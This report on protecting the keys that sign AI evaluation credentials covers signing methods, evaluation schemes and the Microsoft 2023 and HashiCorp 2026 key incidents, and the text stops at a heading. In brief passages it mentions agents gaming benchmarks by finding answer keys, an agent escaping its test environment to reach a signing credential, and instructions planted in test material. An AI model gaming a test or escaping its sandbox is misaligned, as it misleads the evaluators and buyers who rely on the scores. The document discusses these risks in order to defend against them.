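# Key management for signing AI evaluation credentials: hardware security modules, multi-person signing and tamper-evident logs

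## What a signed AI evaluation credential is and how its key can fail

An AI evaluation credential is a signed, machine-readable statement that a named AI system went through a stated evaluation with a stated result. The issuer is the organisation in whose name the statement is made. A relying party is anyone who checks the credential and acts on it, such as a buyer, a regulator or another program. The issuer signs with a secret number, called the signing key, and the relying party checks the signature with a matching public number. Whoever can use the signing key can make credentials that pass this check, so relying parties can trust a credential only as far as they can trust the issuer's control over its key. Key management is the work of keeping that control from the key's creation to its destruction. Software publishers, internet infrastructure operators and financial firms have the longest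 record of doing this, and they rely mostly on tamper-resistant hardware that holds the key, rules that require several people for a signature, and logs that outsiders can check for changes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, print an example of such a credential. AgentDID is a research system in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) prove to each other who they are and what they can do. The example has the title "Agent Capability Assessment" and these fields:

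| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | did:agent:123456789abcdefghi | Identifies the agent |
| Benchmark and version | AgentBench v0.2 (Comprehensive), v0.2.1 | Names the test |
| Score | 0.785 out of 1.000 | Overall result |
| Part scores | Planning 0.82, tool use 0.75, operating system tasks 0.68, lateral thinking 0.89 | Results by type of task |
| Report | A web link | Leads to the full test report |
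| Dataset hash | sha256:e3b0c44... | Fingerprint of the test data |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four part scores. The subject is a decentralized identifier (DID), a name that the agent's owner registers together with the agent's public key, in this case on a blockchain. The evaluation fields don't identify which version of the underlying model took the test, so an owner could presumably swap the model, keep the identifier and go on showing the old score until the credential expired.

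The printed example has no field for the issuer or its signature, but Xu and colleagues describe in their text how the issuer checks an agent and signs its credential. The agent sends the issuer a signed list of claims about itself. The issuer confirms who created the agent and tests which language model it runs on by looking for a hidden statistical mark in its output. The issuer then sends trial queries to the tools the agent lists, runs a standard benchmark, writes the results into the credential and signs it.

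### Hashing, signing and checking

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the function used in the dataset field, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, changing a single character produces an unrelated fingerprint, and no one has published a way to find two different files with the same fingerprint. A relying party who has the test data can therefore hash it and compare the result with the fingerprint in the credential.

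The digits in the example, e3b0c44, are the first digits of the SHA-256 hash of an empty file and are almost certainly a placeholder. An issuer could still sign this credential as it stands, and every signature check would pass even though the fingerprint matches no test data.

A hash alone can reveal that a record has been edited. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a "Portable Evaluation Record" that is content-addressed, meaning that its address is derived from the hash of its contents, so any edit gives it a new address. But anyone can compute a hash, including someone who fabricated the record, so tying a record to an issuer requires a signature.

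AgentDID's prototype uses a common scheme called ECDSA. The issuer's signing key is a large secret number d. Its public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and dG means G added to itself d times by a special rule. Computing Q from d is quick. Getting back from Q to d is infeasible by any published method on today's ordinary computers. To sign a credential whose hash is z, the issuer does the following:

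1. It picks a fresh secret number k and computes the point kG. The horizontal coordinate of that point gives a number r.
2. It computes s = (z + rd) / k, with all arithmetic modulo n, the number of points that G generates.
3. It attaches the pair (r, s) to the credential as the signature.

The relying party hashes the credential to get z, then computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its horizontal coordinate must equal r. Changing any character of the credential changes z, and the match fails. The relying party can do this check without knowing d. If the issuer makes the well-known mistake of using the same k for two different credentials, anyone who sees both signatures can solve the two equations for k and then for d. A bad source of random numbers can therefore expose d even if it never leaves the issuer's device.

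AgentDID adds several checks to this arithmetic. The relying party sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it together with the credential and returns both, which stops an impostor from replaying an old exchange. The relying party then checks that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential belongs to this agent and that it has not expired. In the prototype, the whole process took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain.

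When every check passes, the relying party knows that someone who could use the issuer's key signed exactly these fields, but not whether the score is right. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the format on which AgentDID builds, explicitly warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". W3C, the main standards body for the web, has since made the format a full standard, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

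An AI evaluation result can carry a valid signature and still be wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of recorded results on 174 tasks from two agent benchmarks. The auditors found passing results with no traceable computation behind them, results that did not reproduce, and results that the benchmark's own grader scored at zero when they reran it on the saved output. An issuer could have signed any of these in good faith. Even a reproducible score can mislead. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that a high score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needed that capability to get the score. An agent that finds the answer key can score highly under the grader's rules without needing the capability, and the signature on its score will still be valid. Better key management does not fix these problems. It helps establish whether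 the issuer really made the statement, which a relying party needs to know before it can hold the issuer accountable for a wrong or misleading result.

### How developers sign evaluation results today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the services of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for tools that could support the regulation of AI in use. All four publish descriptive reports of evaluations, but none provides results that an outsider can verify cryptographically. The paper classes this capability as "requires R&D", roughly five to ten years away. That estimate may be fair for proof of how a test ran, but it looks far too long for a plain signature on a result, since the arithmetic above is routine and some smaller projects already use it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists a commercial platform from Indicio that issues credentials to agents as proof of their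 capabilities and authorisations.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, probably has the most visible scheme. In February 2026 it launched Community Evals, which collects benchmark scores from individual models' pages. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the feature relies on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. A score is a few lines of text, and only the dataset, task and value are required. Anyone can propose a score for any model.

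One optional line holds a "verifyToken", which Hugging Face describes as cryptographic proof of an auditable evaluation. If the token is valid, the score gets a "verified" badge. The condition, according to the company's documentation page *Evaluation Results*, is that the evaluation ran in HF Jobs, Hugging Face's computing service, with an open-source testing program called inspect-ai. On the same page, Hugging Face labels the feature a work in progress and does not explain how it makes a token or who inside the company can make one. The field is older than Community Evals. In Hugging Face's *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, a bot offers a model's owner the token as a sign that the company's automatic evaluator produced the scores.

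So the badge is evidence about where a test ran. This is useful because the model's developer can't just type in a better number, though Hugging Face could. "Verified" means something different on Evaluation Cards, a site that gathers evaluation results. Its *Get a verified checkmark* explains that the checkmark goes to data that arrives through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. That mark shows which account sent the numbers, but the developer may have typed them in. A buyer who sees both marks could easily think they give the same assurance.

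*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec that comes closer to a full signing system, though it signs records of training rather than of separate evaluations. Customers upload data and settings but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model for them in an isolated container and monitors the training. It then hashes the data, the finished model, the logs and the performance figures, lists the hashes in a "bill of materials" and signs it. Writing and signing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had taken 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, so the added time is not a good reason to leave records unsigned.

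The platform manages one key pair and signs everything with it. In tests the system reliably detected changes to its files, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards could fail if someone obtained the private key. They recommend hardware security modules and regular replacement of keys. They do not intend the present version for production, and they suggest that a production version could give each customer or project a separate key. With a single key, a thief could forge records for every customer, and the platform could not withdraw the key without casting doubt on every genuine record it had signed.

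The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP) has no signing key because its reports are unsigned. It is an open protocol for running the same tests on agents built with different software. The testing program starts the agent, moves it forward one step at a time, reads its answers and the tools it called, and writes a report. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, write that the reports are unsigned files that anyone who handles them could edit. As of August 2026, they planned to hash the test definition, the agent's version and the model names, and to sign the report. The October page for release 0.10.0 of the *ECP Python SDK*, the toolkit for building agents that follow the protocol, does not mention signed reports. The toolkit comes with a signed statement of who published it and an entry in a public log, so someone who installs it can check where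 the software came from but cannot check the test results in the same way.

AgentDID issues signed credentials, and Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker who corrupts any number of agents and the network itself has only a negligible chance of passing off a false identity or a false state. The proof assumes that the issuer acts correctly. It counts a false credential signed with a trusted issuer's key as a break of the cryptography, so it does not cover an attacker who has stolen the key. This assumption is normal in security proofs, but it means that the issuer's security has to be handled separately.

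### Four ways to lose control of a signing key

A key stored in an ordinary file is easy to copy, and the original stays in place, so the owner sees nothing wrong. Whoever has the copy can sign on any computer without accessing the issuer's systems again. Because the forged signatures are made with the real key, signature verification cannot distinguish them from genuine ones. AgentDID's prototype generates its keys in software and stores them in a local file-based keystore, which is fine for an experiment but would be unsuitable for a public evaluation body's key. The usual defence is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key it does not reveal. An issuer can buy one or use a managed key service, in which a cloud provider keeps the key in its own modules and signs on authorised request.

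A hardware security module signs whatever an authorised machine or account sends it, so an attacker who takes over that machine, or a member of staff who abuses it, can obtain signatures without extracting the key. AIBoMGen has this weakness. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that an attacker could break out of the training container. The platform could then sign a false record with its genuine key, even if that key were kept in hardware. The checkmark from Evaluation Cards similarly depends on a login, so anyone with access to the organisation's account can submit results as the organisation.

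Multi-person signing addresses this by requiring a quorum, m people out of n, to take part in each signature, so that one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to produce one. The issuer can give each person a separate key and require several signatures, or split a single key into shares that sign jointly. Both methods slow signing, and a service that issues thousands of results a day cannot gather a quorum for each.

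Adding signers does not help if all of them approve the wrong content. Signers rarely read the bytes they sign. They read a summary on a screen and trust the software that displays it. If somebody has tampered with that software, or if the evaluation went wrong earlier, careful and fully authorised people will sign a false statement. In AgentDID's prototype, no person checks the content. The issuing service fills the applicant's identifier into a stored template and signs it, so it would accept even the hash of an empty file. Signers can check the content independently by computing the hash on a separate machine or by rerunning the grader on the saved output. The auditors in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* caught some of their bad results by rerunning the grader.

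An issuer also needs a reliable record of what its key has signed. Credentials in the W3C family can carry a revocation status, which the issuer publishes in a compact list format that W3C has specified, but the issuer has to know which credentials to revoke. If it learns that its key was open to misuse for a month, and the signing record is missing or an intruder has edited it, the issuer can only revoke everything from that month or leave any forgeries in circulation. Git history is not a substitute, because it records changes to published scores rather than uses of a key, and whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history. In AIBoMGen, only the platform can write to the store that holds the records, which prevents customers from altering them but leaves the platform's own staff best placed to do so.

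An incomplete record also lets an issuer hide results. With an ordinary benchmark, a buyer has to trust the organiser not to report results selectively. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make forecasts, was created partly to address this problem. It puts every forecast on a blockchain, where anyone can rerun the scoring. This suits forecasts because their outcomes eventually become public, but it would suit a confidential safety test much less well, since few evaluators want to publish their questions.

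A tamper-evident log requires less disclosure because it can hold hashes of credentials instead of the credentials themselves. It lets other parties detect whether an entry has been changed or removed. Outside monitors read the log for entries that should not be there, and witnesses countersign its state after checking that nobody has altered the earlier part. The log does not prevent a forged credential from being issued, but it gives the issuer and everyone else a chance to notice one, provided that relying parties accept only credentials recorded in the log and somebody monitors it.

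## Signing key incidents at Microsoft in 2023 and HashiCorp in 2026

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge login data and read the email of senior US officials. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private-sector experts. The group, which the board links to the Chinese government, entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

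### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to an online email service, the provider's identity system checks the password and issues an access token, a short signed statement of who the person is. The mail server verifies the signature on the token and opens the mailbox that the token names, without seeing the password. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore sign a token for any user.

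Microsoft ran two identity systems with separate signing keys, one for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and one for organisations, now called Entra ID. Storm-0558 had a consumer key from 2016, which should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had, at customers' request, set up a single web address where software could find the public keys of both systems. It did not adequately update the code libraries that check tokens, so they did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. Mail software found the consumer key at the shared address, confirmed that the forged token's signature was valid and accepted the token for an organisation's mailbox. Together, the key and this flaw could have given the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

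The software checked the signature correctly but didn't check whether this key was authorized to sign this kind of statement. An evaluation body could easily make the same mistake. If it signs quick automated benchmark results with one key and full safety evaluations with another, and publishes both public keys in one list, software that accepts any key on the list will accept a safety credential signed with the benchmark key, which is probably the less protected of the two. The list has to state what each key may sign, and relying parties' software has to enforce those limits. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that a provider use the same checking library everywhere, because Microsoft's use of different libraries made it harder to apply the correct checks and slowed the repair.

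### Why the 2016 key still worked

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. Its consumer identity system was more than 20 years old and relied on staff to replace keys by hand, which they did infrequently. The company had automated key replacement in its enterprise system and planned to do the same for the consumer system, but had not yet done so. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. In June 2023 the key was still valid, 27 months after its planned retirement.

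Pausing manual key replacement after an outage was a natural reaction, because an outage is visible within minutes and has a clear cause, while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. But Microsoft set no end date for the pause and no reminder to resume. The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if the company had kept up manual replacement, finished automating it and set alerts for ageing keys.

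### An unexplained theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key. They ranged from an insider stealing the key during its creation to an attacker breaking public-key cryptography with a quantum computer. On 6 September 2023 the company published what it called the most probable explanation. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a file of memory contents that engineers use to find faults. According to this account, the file contained the key and ended up in a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's hijacked account.

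Parts of this account were well founded. Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft believes it got in through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. But Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised this soon after publishing and told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024. In the correction, the leading hypothesis still involves operational errors and the debugging environment. Microsoft had no logs of the key leaving its systems, so it could neither confirm nor rule out this hypothesis. When the review closed, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen.

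The review treats a loss by unknown means as "far more significant" than the loss alone, since the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness. It also leaves open whether the group took other keys the same way. The crash came a month after the key was due to be retired. If the crash-dump theory is right, retiring the key on time would have made it useless to anyone who later found it in the file.

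### Microsoft's move to hardware and automatic replacement

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that both identity systems now generate, store and automatically replace their token signing keys in its managed HSM service, according to TechTarget. This deals with two of the known weaknesses, because a server that requests signatures should no longer leave a copy of the key in a file if it crashes, and nobody has to remember to replace the keys.

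The servers that request signatures still needed protection. *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported in April 2025 that Microsoft had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host software cannot read it, and was still moving the enterprise service. According to Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 progress report, about 95% of the enterprise signing machines are in that protected environment, and Microsoft rates its work on signing keys as "significant progress".

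These figures are Microsoft's own. Such a repair is slow at a company of that size. Microsoft made the HSM announcement about 15 months after the intrusion and reached 95% of the enterprise machines well over two years after it. An evaluator setting up its first signing service can avoid most of this work by never putting the key in a file. As late as April 2025, Microsoft's head of security described the changes as closing the routes that the company "suspect[s]" the group used.

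### HashiCorp's hijacked accounts

IBM's subsidiary HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure, and Vault, which stores other companies' passwords and keys. It signs its releases so customers can check where they came from. Like most software companies, it uses continuous integration (CI), in which servers run jobs that build and test the code whenever somebody changes it. These jobs often need passwords and access keys, which GitHub, the site that hosts HashiCorp's code, supplies to each job as "secrets".

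On 5 December 2026, an intruder used two of HashiCorp's automation accounts to steal such secrets. Singh (2026) reconstructs the day from GitHub's public logs in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*. One account handled Vault releases and the other synchronized documentation. Between 13:59 and 19:54 UTC, the accounts sent hostile code to 12 repositories, the separate projects in which a company keeps its code.

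None of this code entered an official version of any product. Both accounts could create new branches, which are working copies of a project, and GitHub gave the jobs defined in a new branch access to the project's secrets. Rules that protect the main branch therefore didn't stop the intruder. In the Vault repository, the first job had the harmless-sounding name "docs-check". It sent eight secrets to the intruder's server, and the account deleted the branch two minutes later. In two other repositories, the intruder added a test file and let HashiCorp's existing test job run it. When network connections timed out, the hostile jobs wrote secrets into downloadable files and job logs, which controls on outgoing traffic don't cover.

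The first public report was Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, from a security company. HashiCorp answered in a bulletin that it updated over three days, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026). Side by side, the accounts run as follows:

| Date in December 2026 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December | Aikido | Credentials left the build systems of at least six repositories. They "appear to include" release keys and credentials for Signore, HashiCorp's signing service. Aikido found no malicious release. |
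| 7 December | Singh | Secrets reached the intruder's servers from four repositories. In a fifth, hostile jobs wrote Signore credentials, release keys and a publishing token into downloadable files. |
| 7 December, 18:51 UTC | HashiCorp | The company has no evidence of compromised releases. It is replacing affected credentials and restricting new releases. |
| 8 December, 21:49 UTC | HashiCorp | The inquiry into the "Signore1" signing key is complete and found no evidence that anyone compromised or took it. Signing records for 4 to 8 December show no unauthorised successful release signing. Work on other credentials continues. |
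| 9 December, 16:13 UTC | HashiCorp | Someone has gained unauthorised access to HCP Terraform, the hosted version of the product. The company has suspended the service. It has verified its published releases as authentic. |

The researchers' counts differ mostly because Singh counts only the four repositories whose logs show a reply from the intruder's server, while Aikido counts every repository from which it believes credentials left the build system.

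The larger disagreement is over whether the signing key was stolen. The headline of Irei (2026), *HashiCorp tells users to pause upgrades after signing keys stolen*, stated the theft as fact on 8 December, the same day HashiCorp reported no evidence of it. Both sets of findings can be right, since an intruder can steal a credential for a signing service without getting the key inside it. It is less clear what the "release keys" in the researchers' lists are. They could be passwords for publishing files rather than cryptographic signing keys, and HashiCorp's 8 December finding covers only the key it calls Signore1.

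Otto (2026), in *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems*, reports that several defences held. HashiCorp's internal secrets server refused connections from GitHub's machines, Amazon rejected attempts to borrow the company's cloud roles, and GitHub stopped some of the jobs as suspicious. Oliver Smith, a researcher at Aikido, told Otto that the activity was probably the middle part of a larger intrusion, which had begun before 5 December and likely continued outside GitHub. The next day's news about HCP Terraform is consistent with Smith's view, though HashiCorp (2026), in its status notice of 9 December, did not connect the two events. The investigation was still open then. ThreatRoundup's *HashiCorp’s Own Bots Were Turned on Its Release Signing Keys* (2026) points out that Aikido's report does not explain how the intruder took over the two accounts.

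### Key age and scheduled replacement

Microsoft's stolen key was about seven years old. HashiCorp did not give the age of the Signore1 key in its statements of 8 and 9 December, so only the Microsoft case shows the danger of replacing a key too late. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that cloud providers replace such keys automatically and often, for example monthly. With monthly replacement, a key stolen in mid-2021 would have expired long before May 2023. The case for short key lifetimes has probably grown stronger since then. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes attackers who use frontier AI models to find weaknesses and chain them together faster than people could by hand.

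An evaluator can't copy the monthly schedule without some thought, because access tokens usually expire within hours or days and a buyer may need to check an evaluation credential a year later. The answer is to give each key a short period for signing and a longer one for checking. A planned replacement could go like this:

1. The issuer creates the new key and publishes its public half, with its purpose and start date.
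2. It waits, perhaps a week, until relying parties' software has fetched the new list.
3. It signs a test credential with the new key and checks it with the same software that relying parties use.
4. It starts to sign real credentials with the new key. If something breaks, it can go back to the old one.
5. After a few days it destroys the old signing key. The old public key stays on the list, with an end date for signing, until the last credential that depends on it has expired.

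Because the two keys overlap, a failed replacement need not interrupt the service, as happened at Microsoft before it stopped replacing keys. The issuer also needs an alarm for any key past its end date. This alarm should run separately from the program that replaces keys, since that program can't report its own failure if it has stopped.

If a key signs for three months and each credential lasts twelve, the public key has to stay on the list for about fifteen months. A thief who copied the key early on could sign a false credential in month fourteen and date it to month three. The date inside the credential doesn't prevent this, because the thief writes it. Relying parties need a timestamp from an independent source, such as a timestamping service, and should reject any signature from a retired key that lacks a timestamp from the key's signing period.

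In January 2023, HashiCorp replaced several signing keys as a precaution after a security alert from CircleCI, a supplier of build services. *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) explains that HashiCorp's Windows signatures carried a timestamp, so Windows could keep accepting programs signed before the old certificate was revoked. On Apple computers, however, revocation would have prevented every program signed with the old certificate from starting. HashiCorp therefore waited 90 days before revoking that certificate so that users could download new versions. It had no sign that the keys had been stolen, but if they had been, the thief could also have used the Apple signing key during those 90 days.

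Unplanned key replacement can also create work for relying parties. In 2026 GitHub replaced the signing key for Enterprise Server, the version of its product that customers run on their own machines. In its *Investigation update*, GitHub told customers to run a script twice on every server, because two accounts on each server stored the key. Some customers will presumably do this late. An evaluator that replaces its key every three months finds out early whether its relying parties' software picks up new keys automatically.

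### Where the key is kept and which accounts can use it

Storm-0558 had the key and signed tokens with its own malware, so it did not need an account on Microsoft's signing system. Microsoft found no evidence of a break-in at that system. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft had not protected the key material well enough. It recommends isolated storage, with dedicated HSMs where feasible, but accepts that traditional HSMs may not handle the volume at some providers. An evaluator is unlikely to reach that limit, even if it signs thousands of credentials a day.

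HashiCorp did not say where it keeps the Signore1 key in its statements of 8 and 9 December either. But build jobs held credentials for a signing service, which suggests that the key was stored elsewhere. If so, an intruder with those credentials would have had to use HashiCorp's service for every forgery, and the company could have recorded each one and ended the access by cancelling a password. Microsoft could stop Storm-0558 only by revoking the key itself. An evaluator should therefore never store its signing key among its build system's secrets, even encrypted, because the build system has to decrypt a secret before a job can use it.

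Moving the key doesn't determine who may request a signature. At HashiCorp, the documentation account ran a job that printed Amazon access keys from the repository of Packer, a tool for building machine images. The account could write to the repository, and anyone who could do that could define a job, so it had access to cloud credentials even though nobody would have listed it as having such access. In a similar case from early 2026, Boost Security's *20 Days Later* found that Aqua Security, the maker of the security scanner Trivy, used the token of a single automation account in at least 33 automated jobs, so the theft of that token exposed a large part of Aqua's code.

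An evaluator can make a more accurate list of its signers by checking which accounts can change the code or settings of any job that receives the signing credential. If these include a documentation bot, the evaluator should remove the bot's write access or move signing to a separate repository. It can also make the credential available only to jobs from a reviewed branch, so that a newly created branch cannot get it. Limiting where requests may come from also helps, as at HashiCorp, where the secrets server rejected valid-looking requests that came from the wrong machines.

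A signing credential is at greater risk of exposure in AI evaluation than in ordinary software builds because the pipeline runs the system under test, which may be an agent that can write and execute code. If the same machine holds the credential, an agent that escapes its test environment could find it, and so could anyone who has planted instructions in the test material. The machine that runs the agent should only write out results. A second machine, which never executes anything the agent produced, should check that the results belong to a scheduled evaluation and then request the signature.

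### Finding out what a key has signed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the forged tokens on 15 June 2023, through a log that recorded each access to a mailbox. Its security staff had written their own alarm for unusual access, called "Big Yellow Taxi". Few, if any, of the other victims had the premium licence required for the log, and Microsoft could not supply the missing records afterwards because it had not collected them.

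While the key was active, Microsoft's systems could not easily distinguish genuine tokens from forged ones. This became easier after Microsoft revoked the key, because its identity system no longer signed with it and any new signature had to be the intruder's. The Cyber Safety Review Board prefers what it calls stateful tokens. The provider gives each token a unique identifier, records it in a database when issuing the token, and rejects any token that is not in the database. Google already relied on stateful tokens as far as possible.

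The review notes that this does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system, because they can't consult its database. An evaluator's relying parties are all outsiders too, but an evaluator issues far fewer statements than a login system, so it can publish the identifier and hash of every credential for them to check.

HashiCorp was in a much better position because it had records of its signing activity and could report on them three days after the intrusion. Those records cover only signatures made by the service, not any made elsewhere with a copied key, so the result depends on the separate finding that the key did not leave. The period covered begins on 4 December, but Smith thinks the intruder gained access to the accounts through earlier activity. HashiCorp's later check of published releases partly fills that gap, but it would not detect a signed file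 that an intruder had kept for a later attack. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's word for all of this.

An evaluator can make its records easier to check by keeping three counts in different places: evaluations completed, signatures made by the HSM or signing service, and credentials in the public register. If a month ends with 411 evaluations, 412 signatures and 411 registered credentials, the evaluator has one signature to explain. It should also record refused signing requests, because a run of failed attempts may be the first sign of a stolen access credential.

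The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends logging every access to private keys and keeping those logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward, with ten years or more for some high-value records. For a key that signs for three months, the minimum is 27 months. By contrast, Microsoft based its published start date for the intrusion on a standard 30-day retention period, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier.

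## CalyxOS and the move from key files to hardware

A small team at the Calyx Institute, a US non-profit, develops CalyxOS, a privacy-focused version of Android for more than 25 phone models. In August 2025 the team stopped issuing updates after two senior people left: Nicholas Merrill, the institute's president and founder, and Chirayu Desai, the technical lead. CalyxOS (2025) told users it had no reason to think anyone had compromised its signing keys, but it replaced them because good practice is to change keys when senior people with access to them leave.

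The team expected the work to take four to six months, but it took eleven. On 1 July 2026 CalyxOS (2026) announced its first full release signed with keys held in hardware security modules, and by August it was releasing updates on a normal schedule (CalyxOS, *August 2026 Security update*, 2026). The new signing system caused only part of the delay. In its April progress report, CalyxOS also describes a server failure that set the work back a few weeks and Google's decision to publish Android's source code less often.

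During the change, users' phones received no security fixes for most of a year, and the CalyxOS team advised users to uninstall the system. When CalyxOS returned, anyone with an old version had to wipe the phone and install the new one, because an Android phone checks its operating system against a public key stored on it, and those phones had only the old key. An evaluation body can avoid this problem if relying parties' software fetches the current public keys from a list instead of having one key built in.

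### New keys instead of imported ones

An HSM can usually import an existing key, which would have spared users the reinstallation. The team decided against importing because nobody can tell how many copies of a key file exist. One may be in an old backup or on a former colleague's laptop, and moving the official copy into an HSM would not remove the others. The project's own account, *Lessons from CalyxOS signing process redesign*, says that fresh keys gave it a clean slate.

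That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't explain why updates had to stop in the meantime, since the old keys still worked. On 27 August 2025 the team sent one last update to warn users about the pause, presumably signed with the old keys, since the phones would have rejected any others. It could perhaps have kept sending security fixes the same way while it built the new system. Instead, the pause exposed users to known flaws in Android to avoid a forgery risk for which the team had no evidence. With its technical lead gone, the team may not have had the staff to do both.

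### Choosing a device

In November 2025 CalyxOS listed eight criteria for its signing system. It had to be available, affordable, secure, expandable, auditable, redundant, easy to access and in keeping with the institute's mission, which includes promoting open-source technology. The team considered Amazon's cloud HSM service, two lines of data-centre equipment (Thales Luna and Entrust nShield), the cheaper Nitrokey NetHSM and two small USB devices, the YubiHSM 2 and the Nitrokey HSM 2. Many were secure enough but failed on price, delivery, auditing or openness.

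The team chose Yubico's YubiHSM 2, which cost about $650, compared with thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for the larger machines. Team members in several parts of the world could get it, and it comes with open-source software tools. The Nitrokey HSM 2 is a cheaper and less proprietary device, but the team couldn't get it at the time and saw no sign that it keeps an audit log.

The Nitrokey can require several people to authenticate before anyone can use it, according to *Nitrokey HSM*, a discussion on Nitrokey's support forum. The YubiHSM 2, which the team chose, records what each operator does but can't require a second person to take part. This was probably a reasonable compromise for a group that badly needed to resume releases. The team regards the YubiHSM 2 as an interim solution and has kept its keys transferable, so that a later move to better hardware won't force users to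 reinstall again.

### How an HSM signs

Programs communicate with most HSMs through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands that the standards body OASIS maintains. A signature takes six steps:

1. The program loads the manufacturer's PKCS#11 library and opens a session with the device.
2. It logs in with a password or PIN.
3. It looks up the signing key by its label and receives a handle, a reference number that is of no use outside the device.
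4. It sends the handle and the data to sign, usually a hash of the document.
5. The device computes the signature on its own chip and returns it.
6. The program logs out and closes the session.

In the ECDSA scheme that AgentDID uses, the HSM picks the random number k and does the arithmetic with the secret number d internally. It receives only the hash and returns only the pair (r, s). An intruder who controls the computer can request signatures only while the HSM is connected, so the CalyxOS team signs by hand on a dedicated computer and connects the HSM only when needed. The team accepts the risk that an attacker with physical possession of the HSM and the resources of an intelligence service might still extract a key from the chip.

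Because the commands are standard, a program should work with any manufacturer's device, but developers test few combinations. Debusine, a build system for the Debian operating system, supports any HSM with a PKCS#11 interface, though its developers have tested it only with the YubiHSM 2.

CalyxOS had more trouble, because all three programs that sign parts of an Android build support PKCS#11 but none worked properly without changes. Apksigner never closed its sessions, so the HSM ran out of them partway through a build and could not continue. Signapk had so many faults that the team replaced it with apksigner. Apksigner also reloaded the full list of keys every time it started, which is slower with an HSM than with a file, so the team wrote a batch mode that loads the list once. An older Android signature format needs a separate HSM operation for every file in an app. The team dropped it,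 since recent versions of Android don't need it.

An evaluation credential is a single short document, so an evaluator would avoid most of these problems. The evaluator should still test what happens when its signing program crashes with a session open.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, including HSMs. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the hardware and firmware, and a joint programme of the two governments then issues a certificate at one of four levels.

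| Level | Main requirements added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly; a pure software product can qualify |
| 2 | Visible traces of any physical tampering; users log in by role |
| 3 | Strong resistance to tampering, and erasure of secrets if someone opens the case; users log in as individuals |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; login with more than one factor |

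The previous version, FIPS 140-2, had the same four levels. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, says the new version adds tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from the device's power use.

Certificates under the old standard have lost most of their value to new buyers. Under the transition rules of NIST, the US standards agency, federal agencies could rely on them fully until 21 September 2026. Since then the certificates have been on a "Historical" list, and agencies may use the modules only in existing systems. An evaluator that buys an HSM today and hopes to serve government customers should therefore ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate, although the change in status did not make the older devices less secure.

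It should also check the exact model. Yubico sells an ordinary YubiHSM 2 and a YubiHSM 2 FIPS, and recommends the FIPS model to customers who need FIPS 140-3 certification. An older Yubico manual warns that the owner has to delete everything on the device before switching it into its certified mode, so the owner should do this before creating any keys.

Certification was not among CalyxOS's eight criteria. A certificate covers the module but not the computer that sends it data or the people who know the passwords.

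### Wrapped keys

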